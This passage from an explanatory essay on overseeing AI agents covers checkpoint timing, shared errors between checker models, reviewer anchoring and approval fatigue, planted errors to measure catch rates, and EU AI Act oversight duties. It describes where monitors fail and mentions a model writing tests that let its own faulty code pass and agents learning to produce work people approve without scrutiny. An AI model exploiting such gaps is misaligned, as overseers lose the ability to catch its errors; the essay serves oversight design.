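The right form depends on the task. For a puzzle or a delivery schedule, the model can list each move and the resulting position. A program can then replay the moves and report the first position the model got wrong. For a mathematical argument, the model can write a formal proof. For a calculation from documents, it can quote the source of every number, as the court assistant did with its recommendations.

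For code, the reviewer should ask for a test of each requirement instead of a general assurance that the code works. It's safer for the reviewer to work out the expected results from the requirements than to let the model supply them. A model that ignored refunds when writing the code, as in one task in *Looks Fine to Me*, may ignore them again when writing the test, and the code would then pass.

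Somebody has to write the rules or expected results beforehand, and the check covers only what they thought to include. Agents are harder to oversee because people often read an agent's own summary of its work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend comparing such summaries with the raw log of what the agent did. They also suggest using programs to check whatever requires no judgement before a person sees the work.

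### Checking before an error spreads

Checking a long task partway through can save a lot of work. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps, and any error makes the later steps useless. If a reviewer looks only at the end and sends the agent back to the start whenever something is wrong, the agent needs an average of about 273 steps to produce a correct result. If the reviewer checks after every 20 steps, the agent only has to repeat the latest block, and the average falls to about 122. The average number of checks rises from 2.7 to 6.1, but each covers a fifth as much work.

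This calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every error and that the error rate is constant. Self-conditioning strengthens the case for early checks, because errors left in the text can cause further ones. For the same reason, the agent should restart from the last approved point with the faulty steps removed from its text.

Equally spaced checks are rarely best in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a timely handover to someone else is more valuable when early errors can't be undone. The most important check therefore comes just before an action such as sending money, deleting files or publishing a result. Letting the agent plan a few steps past a difficult decision before the check can help, since Pushkin and Abbé found that a bad move may be detectable only through a later contradiction. But the agent shouldn't carry out any irreversible step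 until the check is complete.

People who must repeatedly permit an agent to continue can stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem Mitchell and colleagues describe as "approval fatigue". They recommend letting the agent act alone within set limits and having people review a complete unit of work, with all its changes visible together, instead of approving every small action. They draw on research into automation and interface design, and didn't test how many checkpoints an agent's overseer can handle.

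### When a second model helps

Checking a model's work with a second model is cheaper and faster than using a person, but it adds little if the second model accepts the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share errors in two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

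When two models both answered wrongly, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. More accurate models were also more likely to do so, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared companies and, where they had the data, shared designs. Using one model's answers to grade the others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because their wrong answers were marked right whenever the grading model had made the same error.

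Shared errors also limit how much voting between models helps. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

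$$\mathrm{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1 - p_1)\,p_2(1 - p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were uncorrelated, only 1% of false claims would pass both. With a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% pass both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 3.3%. Halving each checker's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 2.0%, so in this example improving accuracy helps more than reducing the correlation.

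Those two correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open models, which used probes to read each model's judgement of a claim. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for mixed pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs, and with another kind of probe it was slightly higher. Choosing a checker from a different company therefore reduces shared errors less than the lower correlation suggests.

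Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The method misses errors where a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

Other evidence is more favourable to using a second model as a checker. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check agents' work against lists of requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. The models differed in strictness, which would help to reduce the overlap. But a low overlap can still be higher than chance, because two checkers that each erred independently on 10% of cases would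 share only about 5% of their combined errors. In a different kind of grading, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of JEV's confident errors.

The most practical test is *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these reviews with one by another company's model raised the share to 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from the reviewer's ability as much as its independence. A lightweight outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model.

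On this evidence, a second model is worth using if it is strong. Its objections are more useful than its approval because they give a person specific steps to examine, whereas the two models may agree only because they made the same error.

### Keeping the human judgement separate

People make more useful partners for a model than other models do, because their errors are less like the model's. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, compared with 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Out of every 1,000 questions, unaided groups of people were right on 127 that Sonnet got wrong, and Sonnet was right on 155 that they got wrong. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would raise accuracy from 65.3% for Sonnet alone to 78.0%.

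It is hard to tell whether to believe the person or the model when they disagree. Someone settling those 282 disagreements would need to be right more than 55% of the time to do better than always accepting Sonnet's answer. Shi and colleagues tried automatic rules based on the confidence of the person and the model, in 260 combinations of task, signal and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the better partner alone. A rule based on the question's content found more of the model's errors than one based on how consistently the model answered when asked repeatedly, but it also overrode more of the model's right answers.

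Combining human and model judgements can help only if people keep the judgements that differ from the model's, and seeing the model's advice tends to make people drop them. For example, when people judged household-robot plans that were unsafe, their accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% when they saw Sonnet's suggested answers. It therefore makes sense for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the model's. Mitchell and colleagues expect this to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It also leaves a record of how often the model changed the reviewer's mind.

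Recording a judgement first is slower, because the reviewer has to do some of the work the model was meant to save. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this approach on model answers that are wrong but expressed with high confidence, though their own experiments didn't include it. Until such tests exist, it seems reasonable to reserve the approach for a random sample and for the most serious decisions. Another option is to show reviewers evidence without a verdict. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they received its search results but not its conclusion.

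### Whether agents push people out of oversight

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them, so the problem is not only in the design of individual checks. They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an industrial system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current state, yet they must take over when it fails. An agent also produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so its overseer starts to approve whatever looks plausible. If developers then train on those approvals as signs of success, the next agent may become better at producing work that people approve without looking closely.

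Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions in a plan that is still changing. Another objection is that clearer explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but point out that a tired reviewer may not read them and that an explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer.

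The risk seems real, but the argument is stronger on why skills might fade than on how quickly they fade in people who oversee agents. Much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, from essay writing with AI and from users' own reports. Over a much shorter period, the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* got better at fixing hidden defects after seeing how their earlier solutions turned out. Oversight may therefore depend heavily on whether reviewers find out what they missed, which they rarely do in ordinary work.

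Planted errors could provide that feedback. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in an agent's output and treating a miss as a reason for the reviewer to take a break, change tasks or get more training. This is also the most direct way to measure the catch rate, which the review-budget example assumed to be 60%. A team would need a fair number of planted errors, since a reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere between about 39% and 78%. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, including missing steps, or the measured rate will be too high.

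Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers, having them regularly do the task without AI, and keeping the reviewer's role separate from that of anyone who benefits from approval. Two of these measures, planting errors and recording review time, are forms of workplace surveillance. Reviewers who know their employer tracks their time may learn to leave a page open longer without reading it more carefully.

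### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In proportion to the risk, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
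- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The two-person rule is the closest the article comes to requiring an independent check, but it doesn't require the second person to decide before learning the first person's view.

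The article sets no minimum catch rate, and it doesn't require planted errors, random checks or that reviewers make their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. It addresses automation bias by making people aware of it, which may not be enough. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that the automatic checks were limited and still left most of the hidden defects in place. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias between AI providers and the organisations that use their systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, those organisations must still assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

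None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.
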